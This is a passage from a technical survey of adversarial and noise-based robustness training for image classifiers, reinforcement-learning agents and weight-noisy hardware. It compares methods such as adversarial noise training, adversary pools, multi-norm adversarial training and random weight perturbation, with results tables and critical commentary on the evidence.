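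Learned noise can fool a classifier at a much smaller length than ordinary noise. On half the test images, Gaussian noise fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 at a length of 39.0 or less, uniform noise at 39.1, and noise from newly trained generators at only 15.7. Training on Gaussian noise raised the Gaussian figure to 74.8 and the figure for newly trained generators to 31.8, whereas ANT raised them to 136.7 and 95.4. The 95.4 was measured with four generators that were not used in training, so it is a fair test of whether the robustness extends beyond the classifier's own generator. But those four had the same design as the training generator, so the result is little evidence of robustness to blur or fog.

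Three features keep the classifier from adapting too narrowly to one generator.

In each batch, 50% of the images are clean, 30% carry noise from the current generator, and 20% carry noise from earlier versions of the generator, saved at regular intervals. The clean images maintain accuracy on images without added noise. The earlier noise is meant to keep the classifier from forgetting how to handle it. This idea comes from experience replay in reinforcement learning, where a program keeps training on stored past experience.

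The program also replaces the generator three times per epoch with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier, so an 80-epoch run uses about 240 generators. A generator trained alongside the classifier may get stuck at a local optimum and keep refining noise that no longer does much harm. A new one can find a different weakness, much as PGD benefits from several random starting points.

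The third feature, which is optional, replaces the 1×1 convolutions in one layer with 3×3 ones. This lets the noise at neighbouring pixels vary together, so the generator can produce small specks and streaks. Because this gives the generator more ways to cause errors, Rusak and colleagues cut the norm of the noise from 135 to 70.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | The 12 that are not noise |
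|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| ANT, 1×1 | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| ANT, 1×1, without earlier noise | 75.7% | 48.9% | 46.5% |
| ANT, 3×3 | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| ANT, 1×1, with stylised images | 74.9% | 52.2% | 49.2% |
| ANT, 3×3, with stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Training without noise from earlier generators lowers ANT's accuracy by 2.2 points over all corruptions and leaves it slightly worse than training with plain Gaussian noise. The learned adversary's whole advantage therefore depends on replaying that earlier noise. Rusak and colleagues call the restarts crucial for a robust classifier but report no run without them, so how much the restarts contribute is unknown.

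Correlated noise raised accuracy on snow, which it resembles, from 36% to 39%, but slightly lowered average accuracy. It did better only when combined with stylised images, which are photographs repainted with the textures of artworks. That combination gave the best result in the paper but lowered accuracy on clean images by two points.

On corruptions other than noise, ANT beats Gaussian noise by 0.6 points. Rusak and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary across seeds, and the same score ranged from 46.6% to 47.7% as the generator's size changed, so the advantage may be due to chance. On MNIST-C, a similar benchmark of corrupted digits, both methods scored 92.4%. ANT clearly improves robustness to pixel noise, but the evidence is weak that it prepares a network for other corruptions better than well-tuned Gaussian noise does.

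Adversarial noise training (ANT) does not replace adversarial training. Under PGD with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, an adversarially trained network classified 58.5% of images correctly. The figure was 28.6% with ANT, 28.1% with Gaussian training, and 18.1% for an ordinary network.

### Why the latest adversary is not enough

Game theory gives a simple explanation of why replay helps. In the earlier example, a linear model has two features that both equal the label. The table lists the model's squared error when the adversary can add noise to either feature.

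| | Noise on feature 1 | Noise on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model relies on feature 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Model gives each feature a weight of 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose the noise starts on feature 1. Training moves the model to feature 2, where its error is 0. The most harmful noise is now on feature 2, so the adversary switches, training moves the model to feature 1, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. In every round, the training error falls to 0 but the error against the next adversary is 1. The model in the third row would end the cycle, but training against the latest adversary never settles on it, because its error of 0.2 is worse than 0.

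A mixed strategy, which picks among several moves at random with set probabilities, holds the model in the third row. If the adversary puts the noise on each feature half the time, the best weights are (0.4, 0.4), as before, and the adversary cannot raise the error by favouring either feature. Neither side can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium.

A pool of past adversaries approximates the mixed strategy without anyone calculating it. After two rounds, the pool contains noise on feature 1 and noise on feature 2, and training on both equally gives the weights (0.4, 0.4). If the next adversary puts noise on feature 1 again, that noise makes up two-thirds of the pool and the weights shift to about (0.27, 0.55). The model is now weaker against noise on feature 2, so the next adversary puts noise there, which restores the balance. Each new member changes the pool by less than the one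 before, so the swings in the weights shrink.

Game theorists call this procedure fictitious play. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the average of each player's past moves converges to an equilibrium. This guarantee does not carry over to neural networks, because each update only approximates a best response and there are infinitely many possible noise distributions.

ANT also draws 60% of its noisy images from the current generator, more than fictitious play would. Suppose the current noise in the example is on feature 1 and all the earlier noise was on feature 2. Training only on the current noise gives an error of 0 on that noise and 1 on the earlier noise. With a 60:40 split, the errors are about 0.14 and 0.27, so the 40% share of earlier noise prevents most of the forgetting.

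### A pool of adversaries in text classification

The same problem arises when the adversary uses a model's internal representation instead of perturbing its input. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to identify a writer's native language from English text. Ordinary classifiers rely on the topic for this task, guessing Swedish when the text mentions Sweden. To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues trained an adversary to predict the text's topics from the classifier's internal representation, then trained the classifier to identify the language while making the adversary's prediction uninformative.

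Training against a single adversary seemed to remove the topics from the classifier's encoding in every round. But when the adversary was trained again, it recovered the topics accurately, because the classifier had only encoded them in a different way. The solution was to train a new adversary each round, keep all the old ones, and pick one at random for every update of the classifier, so that a new encoding has to evade all the previous adversaries at once.

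The tests used essays by applicants to American universities and posts from Reddit. The table gives accuracy on the kind of text used in training and on text from other essay prompts or forums.

| Training | Essays, same prompts | Essays, new prompt | Reddit, same forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
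| Pool of adversaries | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

On essays, the pool improved accuracy on new prompts by two points with almost no loss elsewhere. On Reddit, it did worse than training without an adversary in both tests, including the one on other forums that it was meant to improve. The classifier relied less on topics, but this evidently did not make it more accurate where that shortcut was absent. When Kumar and colleagues masked the 20 words most indicative of each language, its accuracy on the same forums fell by 10 points, compared with 20 for the ordinary classifier.

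The comparison with gradient reversal makes the pool look better than the evidence warrants. Gradient reversal trains the classifier and one adversary together, passing the adversary's gradient to the classifier with its sign flipped. It differs from the pool in both its whole training schedule and its number of adversaries, and it barely trained at all on essays, where guessing among 11 languages gives 9% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the new schedule with a single adversary, so it is unknown how much the pool itself adds to accuracy. The best evidence for the pool is that a single adversary, once retrained, kept recovering the topics.

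### Populations of adversaries in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained agents to control simulated robots while an adversary altered the motor commands. The agent could set each command between −1 and 1, and at every moment the adversary could add up to 0.25 to it.

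A robot that must walk east in a wind from the north or the south illustrates the weakness of training against a single adversary. If the adversary always makes the wind blow from the north in a given situation, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops. Similarly, a model trained with the same pattern on every image learns to depend on that pattern. Making the adversary's actions random doesn't help much. If the wind varies little, the robot can still compensate for it, and if it varies a lot from moment to moment, the gusts cancel out. The robot needs to practise against a steady wind that might come from either side.

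Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained several adversaries at once from different random starting weights. Each simulation run uses a single adversary, chosen at random. If the agent learns to cancel one adversary, another can gain by pushing the other way. All the adversaries keep learning, and unlike the pools described above, this population contains no stored past versions.

A test for overfitting matched each agent with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against those from any other seed. Agents trained against three did well against nearly all the adversaries they faced. However, the adversaries in a population may be weaker because each gets a third of the practice, which could explain this result. A more convincing test changed the robot instead. The next table gives average rewards over ten seeds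 when the robot's mass and friction varied ("varied") and when different body parts had extreme friction ("extreme"). The agents in the last column trained directly on the range of masses and frictions used in the "varied" test.

| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, varied | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, extreme | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
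| Half-Cheetah, varied | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| Half-Cheetah, extreme | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, varied | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, extreme | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Training against several adversaries instead of one made a large difference for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and a moderate one for Half-Cheetah. For Ant, the differences are too small to mean much. With more than three adversaries, Hopper's reward on the harder test began to fall. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each adversary then gets too little training, but did not confirm this. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) suggests that the adversaries may also have been too similar. They differ only because of their random starting weights and the randomness in their gradient estimates, and the objective doesn't reward variety.

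In Half-Cheetah, training on the test distribution did not ensure good performance. An agent trained on exactly the masses and frictions of the first test scored about a third lower there than an agent trained on none of them. The agent trained on the test conditions did well at low friction and badly elsewhere. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, the same method became the most robust. They attribute the earlier result to the difficulty of optimising an average over very unequal conditions, where an agent can improve its score on some and neglect the rest.

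They also say they lack a theory of why populations work. The adversaries may approximate a mixed strategy, or having several may just raise the chance that one of them is strong. Giving a single adversary a random signal at the start of each run would help distinguish these explanations, because it could then play a mixed strategy alone.

### Tests on current vision models

Many current vision systems use vision transformers instead of convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Two studies from 2026 test whether robustness gained from training with one type of noise transfers to other types in these models, and their results suggest different answers. Neither study uses a learned noise generator, so they test the transfer of ordinary noise but not the value of replay.

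Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned the transformer ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Despite the title, they did not use an adversarial attack to choose these perturbations. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, and fine-tuning on noise likewise improved accuracy on noisy images. Neither noticeably changed accuracy on the other corruption or on clean images. This is a milder version of what Geirhos and colleagues found, since the lack of transfer came without any harm.

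The new study is weak evidence against the results of Rusak and colleagues, whose Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy on one kind of blur from 39% to 47%. Its strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.26, about half the value that worked best on ResNet-50, and its fine-tuning set was about 1% the size of ImageNet's training set. Each test used 1,000 images, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

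In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on clean images, but at regular intervals added noise to every image for a whole epoch, instead of mixing clean and noisy images in each batch. During noisy epochs, they scaled each weight update to 0.4 times the size of recent clean updates to keep the switch from destabilising training. They report better accuracy on clean images, on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The gain on ImageNet-R is better evidence of transfer than the gain on ImageNet-C, which includes both noise types they trained on.

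The most effective noise depended on the network. Salt-and-pepper noise suited ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise suited the transformer. Wiemann and colleagues trace the difference partly to the average effect of the noise. If salt-and-pepper noise replaces a share p of the pixels, a pixel with value x changes on average by

$$p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right)$$

which pulls the image towards mid-grey, whereas Gaussian noise changes nothing on average. The first-order effect on the loss is this average change multiplied by the loss gradient. They describe the resulting term as a penalty on the size of the gradient, but that doesn't follow. The term can be negative, and they show only that the gradient's size limits how large it can get. What training does reward is a low loss on faded images. Their other explanation is more intuitive: convolutional networks lean heavily on fine local detail, which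 salt-and-pepper noise destroys.

Recent tests have a further problem, because images resembling those in ImageNet-C already occur in LAION-400M, a collection of images gathered from the web, according to *LAION-C* (2025). A model trained on such data may do well on fog or JPEG compression because it saw them in training. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model pretrained on large datasets makes it much more robust than training from scratch, and part of that robustness could come from having seen similar distortions in pretraining. *LAION-C* therefore uses artificial distortions that are rare even on the web. For one of the methods it compares, *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) excludes every noise type in the test sets from the random noise used in training. Neither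 precaution is possible for a model whose training data nobody outside the company can inspect.

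## Attacks of a different shape or strength from those in training

Two attacks can both use PGD and still allow different perturbations if they measure perturbation size differently or have different budgets. The measure determines the shape of the allowed region, and the budget determines how big it is.

### How far the balls reach outside one another

Most attacks on images use one of three limits:

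$$\sum_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon_2, \qquad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon_\infty$$

Of the l1, l2 and l-infinity balls, only the l1 ball is new here. It limits the total change to the input, so an attacker can alter a few values drastically.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, here scaled from 0 to 1. Common budgets are 2000/255 for l1 (about 7.84), 128/255 for l2 (about 0.50) and 8/255 for l-infinity (about 0.031). If an l-infinity attacker changes every value by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an l2 norm of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, which is 3.5 times the l2 budget. An l2 attacker can instead change a single value by 128/255, which is 16 times the l-infinity budget. An l1 attacker can move seven values from 0 to 1 and an eighth value by 0.84. The table shows how far a perturbation within each budget can exceed the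 other two.

| Perturbation from | Multiple of l1 budget | Multiple of l2 budget | Multiple of l-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 ball | 1 | 5.5 | 32 |
| l2 ball | 3.5 | 1 | 16 |
| l-infinity ball | 12.3 | 3.5 | 1 |

These are extremes, but typical points of the l-infinity ball also lie outside the l2 ball. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) compares an l-infinity ball with an l2 ball of the same volume. For ε = 8/255 and images with 3,072 values, the l2 radius is about 0.84. A random point in the l-infinity ball has a mean squared change of ε²/3 per value, so its length is about 8/255 × √1024 ≈ 1.00. This length hardly varies with so many values, so the two balls share almost none of their volume. The paper's proof overstates how fast the overlap shrinks because it uses 2/3 for a mean square that should be 1/3, but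 the conclusion holds with the correct value.

Training against attacks in one norm can give some robustness to attacks in another, but no guarantee where the two norm balls don't overlap. In Araujo and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, every perturbation from l2 PGD fell outside the l-infinity ball, yet a network trained on l-infinity attacks still classified 37% of the perturbed images correctly. An l2-trained network managed 52% and an ordinary one 0%. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a defence against one norm cannot protect well against the other.

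### When robustness to one shape costs robustness to another

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes data on which no classifier can resist both l1 and l-infinity attacks. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y most of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d. With d = 3,072 and α = 2, η is only 0.036, but the sum of the weak features predicts the label with 97.7% accuracy.

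An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η can shift all the weak features to where they would be for the other class, but can hardly move the strong one. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but shifting all the weak ones would require a budget of about 222.

Combining the strong and weak features doesn't help. Suppose the label is +1 and the l-infinity attacker shifts the weak features. The classifier receives a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. If the label is −1 and the l1 attacker flips the strong feature, the classifier receives inputs from the same distribution. Any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to at least 100% and average at least 50%. A classifier that always outputs +1 also has an average error of 50%.

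The trade-off is milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity attacks and 2000/255 for l1 attacks. The network trained only on l-infinity attacks had 71.0% accuracy against them, and the network trained only on l1 attacks had 66.2% accuracy against those. Without a trade-off, a network trained on both could therefore reach 66.2% union accuracy, which is the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack in a set. The best network trained on both reached 61.1%, compared with 16.4% for the network trained only on l-infinity attacks.

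The networks trained on both attacks had 100% training accuracy, so they lost accuracy only on new images. More data may narrow this gap on real images, unlike the limit in the theorem, which no amount of data can remove.

On MNIST, training on all three norms gave only about 50% union accuracy, partly because of gradient masking. With l-infinity training at a budget of 0.3, the first layer learns to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an l-infinity attacker cannot raise them above this threshold. An l1 or l2 attacker can, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD has no direction to follow. Gradient-free attacks do find these perturbations. The l-infinity network had a lower training loss against l1 and l2 PGD than networks trained on those attacks. Multi-step training, like FGSM training, can therefore favor gradient masking.

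Union accuracy is also measured against an attacker who picks one kind of perturbation per image. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a smaller rotation and shift with weaker l-infinity noise, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing l1 and l-infinity noise reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. If the network is close to linear around the image, the effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the two separate effects and cannot exceed the larger one. This argument doesn't apply to rotation, which isn't a simple addition to the image.

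### Three ways to train on several attacks

If A₁, …, Aₙ are the perturbations that n attacks find for an image, the two simplest training losses are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(\theta, x+A_k, y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_k L(\theta, x+A_k, y)$$

A model can be trained against several attacks by averaging the loss over them or by training only on the most harmful one for each image. Both methods run every attack on every image, so computation grows with the number of attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* refines the second method with multi steepest descent (MSD). At each PGD step, MSD tries a move of each perturbation shape, projects each result onto the ball for that shape, and continues from the one with the highest loss, so the search can switch shape partway through.

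Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, reduce the cost by drawing one attack at random for each batch. They add a noise generator trained by meta-learning, which means that the generator learns from how much it helps the classifier to learn. For each batch, the program

1. creates adversarial examples with the chosen attack, and noisy copies of the images with the generator;
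2. makes a temporary update of the classifier on the noisy copies;
3. adjusts the generator so that the temporarily updated classifier has a lower loss on the adversarial examples;
4. updates the real classifier on the adversarial examples, with a penalty if its predictions differ between the clean, adversarial and noisy versions of an image.

This generator is trained to improve the classifier's performance, unlike the one in Adversarial Noise Training, which is trained to worsen it. Madaan and colleagues call the full method MNG-AC. The table gives their results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, at the budgets used above and averaged over three runs.

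| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l1 | l2 | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 86.8% | 44.9% | 26.2% | 55.0% | 25.6% | 4.5 |
| l1 only | 93.3% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.1 |
| l2 only | 89.4% | 28.8% | 54.2% | 65.8% | 28.6% | 3.7 |
| Average of attacks | 86.0% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 65.7% | 34.1% | 16.9 |
| Worst attack | 84.2% | 39.9% | 57.9% | 64.5% | 39.7% | 16.3 |
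| MSD | 82.7% | 43.5% | 54.3% | 63.1% | 42.7% | 16.7 |
| Random attack | 86.6% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 66.9% | 35.0% | 5.5 |
| Random attack, random noise and penalty | 80.3% | 40.6% | 62.0% | 63.5% | 40.6% | 6.8 |
| MNG-AC | 81.7% | 41.4% | 65.4% | 65.2% | 41.4% | 8.4 |

Drawing one attack per batch does as well as averaging all three, in a third of the time. Training evidently doesn't have to use every attack shape on each image, as long as it covers them all eventually. Most of the further gain in union accuracy comes from the consistency penalty. Replacing random noise with the learned generator adds only 0.8 points here, but about 3 on SVHN. MSD has the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 but takes twice as long as MNG-AC.

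The 80.7% for the l1-trained network probably reflects gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, an l1-trained network resisted l1 PGD reasonably well, but its accuracy at an l1 budget of 12 was 7.9% once the tests included gradient-free attacks.

Neither averaging over attacks nor taking the worst one is consistently better. With a smaller network and slightly different budgets, the same paper found averaging better on CIFAR-10 (40.6% union accuracy against 34.9%) and worse on MNIST (34.9% against 42.1%). MSD was best on both, with 47.0% on CIFAR-10 and 58.4% on MNIST.

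### The price of breadth

In tests by Madaan and colleagues, an ordinary network classifies 94.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training on l-infinity attacks lowers that accuracy by about eight points, and training on all three attacks with MSD or MNG-AC lowers it by another four or five. Against l-infinity attacks, MSD is 1.4 points less accurate than a network trained only on those attacks, and MNG-AC is 3.5 points less accurate. Against l2 attacks, MSD is 2.7 points less accurate than a network trained only on l2 attacks, and MNG-AC is 0.6 points less accurate.

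On SVHN, MSD and MNG-AC are both 12 points less accurate against l-infinity attacks than a network trained on those attacks. MSD also loses 11 points on clean images, while MNG-AC loses almost nothing. Against l2 attacks, MNG-AC is more accurate than the l2-trained network, 66.7% to 62.9%.

On Tiny-ImageNet, training against three attack types instead of one brought almost no benefit. Training only on l-infinity attacks gave 29.4% union accuracy in 4.3 hours, while training on the worst of the three attacks gave 29.8% in 24.4 hours. The l-infinity attack was nearly always the hardest to resist, so a network that resisted it usually resisted the others too.

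Additional unlabelled images raised MNG-AC's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.7% to 88.7% and its union accuracy from 41.4% to 47.2%. This supports the idea that part of the trade-off comes from too little data. However, the extra images also increased training time from 8.4 to 78.5 hours.

Training on several attacks did not reliably protect against attacks left out of training. Against rotations and shifts, MNG-AC scored 52.4% on CIFAR-10, slightly below training on the average or the worst attack. When Madaan and colleagues added rotations and shifts to the training attacks, MNG-AC scored 68.9%.

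### Adapting to attacks that appear later

Designers can't train a network on attacks that haven't been invented yet, so *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) updates the network as new attacks appear. The method trains the network for 100 epochs on one known attack, then fine-tunes it for 10 epochs each time another attack is discovered. The fine-tuning can use the new attack alone, the worst known attack for each image, or one known attack per batch, drawn more often if the network currently does badly against it.

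Fine-tuning on a new attack tends to undo robustness to the old ones. To limit this, Dai and colleagues add a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's logits, the raw class scores from which it computes probabilities:

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{x'\in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here h(x) is the list of logits, m is the number of images, C(xᵢ) is the set of versions of image xᵢ that the current attack allows, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They find the maximum with a single gradient step to save time.

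The justification for the penalty is a bound on the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. Apart from a sampling error, the difference is at most a constant times the sum of the logit distances that the two attacks can cause. But while the second attack is unknown, training can directly reduce only the distance that the first attack can cause, so tests are needed to check whether the other distance shrinks too.

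The CIFAR-10 test began with l2 attacks, then introduced StAdv, which moves pixels slightly to warp the image, followed by l-infinity attacks and then ReColor, which shifts the colours. The table covers the first two stages, with fine-tuning only on the new attack.

| Training | Clean | l2 | StAdv | l-infinity | ReColor | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 8.68 |
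| l2, with penalty | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 17.17 |
| Then StAdv | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 2.78 |
| Then StAdv, with penalty | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% | 21.40% | 70.87% | 4.24 |

Ten epochs of training on StAdv reduced accuracy against l2 attacks by 24 points without the penalty and by under 8 points with it. The penalty also raised accuracy against StAdv from 2% to 48% before the network had trained on that attack, but this depended heavily on λ. In a separate comparison with λ = 0.5 instead of 1, accuracy against StAdv was 17.44%. Union accuracy over twelve attacks in that comparison was only 5.94%, up from 0.10% without a penalty, so the network was still far from robust to unforeseen attacks.

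The next table compares ways of covering all four attacks. The hours for continual training add up every stage.

| Training on four attacks | Clean | Average over attacks | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| From scratch, random attack | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 |
| Continual, weighted random attack | 86.64% | 54.41% | 29.44% | 15.69 |
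| Continual, weighted random attack, with penalty | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 |
| Continual, worst attack | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 26.75 |

The penalty doubles the time for initial training. Dai and colleagues describe it as adding little time, which is true only of fine-tuning. Over the whole sequence, fine-tuning on the worst attack without a penalty took just as long and had slightly better union accuracy. The penalty's main advantages are accuracy four points higher on clean images and shorter updates when a new attack appears (3.35 hours against 8.45 at the last stage). On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all the attacks did better than continual training.

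### Larger budgets at test than in training

Balls of the same shape are nested, so a network that is truly robust at one budget is robust at every smaller one. Nothing protects it at larger budgets. For a two-class linear model, the l-infinity attacker with test budget ε′ fails on an example only if

$$y\,(w^\top x + b) > \varepsilon' \lVert w\rVert_1$$

Training at a budget ε pushes an example's score above ε‖w‖₁, and the size of the excess determines how much stronger an attack the example can withstand. If an image's score is 20% above this level after training at 8/255, the image is safe against perturbations up to 9.6/255.

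A deep network can lose robustness much more abruptly as perturbations grow. Tramèr and Boneh found thresholds in MNIST networks that block changes to black pixels unless the changes exceed 0.3, the training budget. This would explain why Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop abruptly just past 0.3.

Results from Madaan and colleagues on CIFAR-10 put an upper limit on an l2-trained network's accuracy at a budget larger than the one used in training. The network scored 65.8% at its training budget of 0.50 and 28.8% under l-infinity attacks of 8/255. Those l-infinity perturbations have an l2 norm of at most 1.74, so an l2 attacker with a budget of 1.74, about 3.5 times the training budget, could use any of them. The network's true robust accuracy against l2 attacks at that budget is therefore at most 28.8%.

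Training at a larger budget than the test can help, as it did with N-FGSM, but at a cost in clean accuracy.

### Noise on the weights

Perturbations to a model's weights, like those to its inputs, can differ in strength between training and test. Some low-power chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, and errors in the conductance change the weight at random, rather than deliberately as an attacker would. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, asked how strong the training noise should be for a given level of weight error at test.

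They compared two methods. Random weight perturbation (RWP) adds Gaussian noise to the weights for each batch, computes the loss gradient at the noisy weights, and uses it to update the original ones. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces the random noise with a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert_2}\right)$$

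Here η is the learning rate. SAM is a single-step form of adversarial training on weights, and like FGSM it only approximates the worst perturbation. Both methods favour flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The noise level σ is relative to the largest weight in each filter, and each accuracy under noise is averaged over ten noise draws and three trained networks.

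| Training | No test noise | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.31% | 77.24% | 71.95% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| RWP, σ = 0.02 | 78.86% | 77.64% | 75.77% | 67.11% | 50.12% |
| RWP, σ = 0.03 | 78.96% | 77.57% | 75.82% | 67.97% | 52.57% |
| RWP, σ = 0.05 | 78.69% | 77.65% | 76.26% | 70.43% | 56.55% |
| RWP, σ = 0.06 | 78.04% | 77.15% | 75.97% | 71.04% | 59.27% |
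| RWP, σ = 0.07 | 77.17% | 76.32% | 75.18% | 70.51% | 59.39% |
| RWP, σ = 0.08 | 77.05% | 76.24% | 75.15% | 70.96% | 61.36% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.27% | 79.12% | 76.82% | 66.51% | 52.93% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.34% | 71.04% | 66.98% | 50.85% | 19.02% |

Training with too little noise hurts performance. At a test level of 0.07, the network trained at 0.02 scored nine points below the one trained at 0.07. For RWP, the best training level was always above the test level. At a test level of 0.02, its advantage over training at the test level was a negligible 0.01 points. At 0.07, the advantage was about two points, and the best training level was the highest one tried, so even stronger noise might do better.

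Jacobson and colleagues explain this with a bound on the loss on new images. The bound is the sum of the training loss under noise and a term that shrinks as the training noise grows. Stronger noise makes the training images harder to fit but narrows the gap between the loss on training images and the loss on new ones. Their results on Tiny-ImageNet fit this account, since the network trained at 0.08 had the highest noisy training loss at every noise level but also the best accuracy on new images.

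SAM was best for weak noise and RWP for strong noise. Raising ρ did not make SAM suitable for strong noise, because large steps soon drove the weights into flat regions where the gradients were too small for training to progress. Increasing the perturbation gradually from zero helped both methods. At a test noise level of 0.07, it raised the best SAM result from 53.61% to 60.24% and the best RWP result from 61.36% to 65.27%.

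The same pattern appeared in simulations of two kinds of memory chip. On resistive memory, which has large errors, RWP with gradually increasing noise reached 74.33%, compared with 68.42% for the best SAM network and 65.61% for ordinary training. On a type of flash memory with errors about a tenth as large, SAM reached 80.84% and ordinary training reached 79.31%, while every RWP network scored lower than both.

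## Noise that is fresh in training and frozen or absent at evaluation

The chip errors in the last section add unwanted noise to a network's weights, but some designers add noise deliberately as a defence. The robustness of such a network depends on whether the noise is fresh, frozen or absent at evaluation, and on what the attacker knows about the noise.

### Noise sizes learned in training

Too little noise does nothing and too much ruins accuracy, so He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training find the amount. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) replaces each weight w in layer l with

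$$\tilde w = w + \alpha_l\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_l^2)$$

Here σₗ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, so αₗ expresses the noise as a multiple of their own spread. Each layer has one α, which starts at 0.25, and the network draws a new η for every weight each time it runs. The same formula can add noise to inputs or activations. Training then minimises over the noise sizes as well as the weights:

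$$\min_{\theta,\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12 L(\tilde\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12 \max_{\delta\in S} L(\tilde\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where θ̃ stands for the noisy weights. The gradient for α multiplies each weight's gradient by its noise draw and adds up the results. If the noise in that draw pushed the loss up, the update makes α smaller.

He et al. trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Without adversarial examples, every noise coefficient α shrank below 0.01, since noise only made the training images harder to fit. With adversarial training, the early layers kept substantial noise, with α reaching 0.771 in the fifth layer. The adversarially trained network with noise classified 84.89% of clean images correctly and 45.94% under 7-step PGD, compared with 83.84% and 39.14% for adversarial training without noise.

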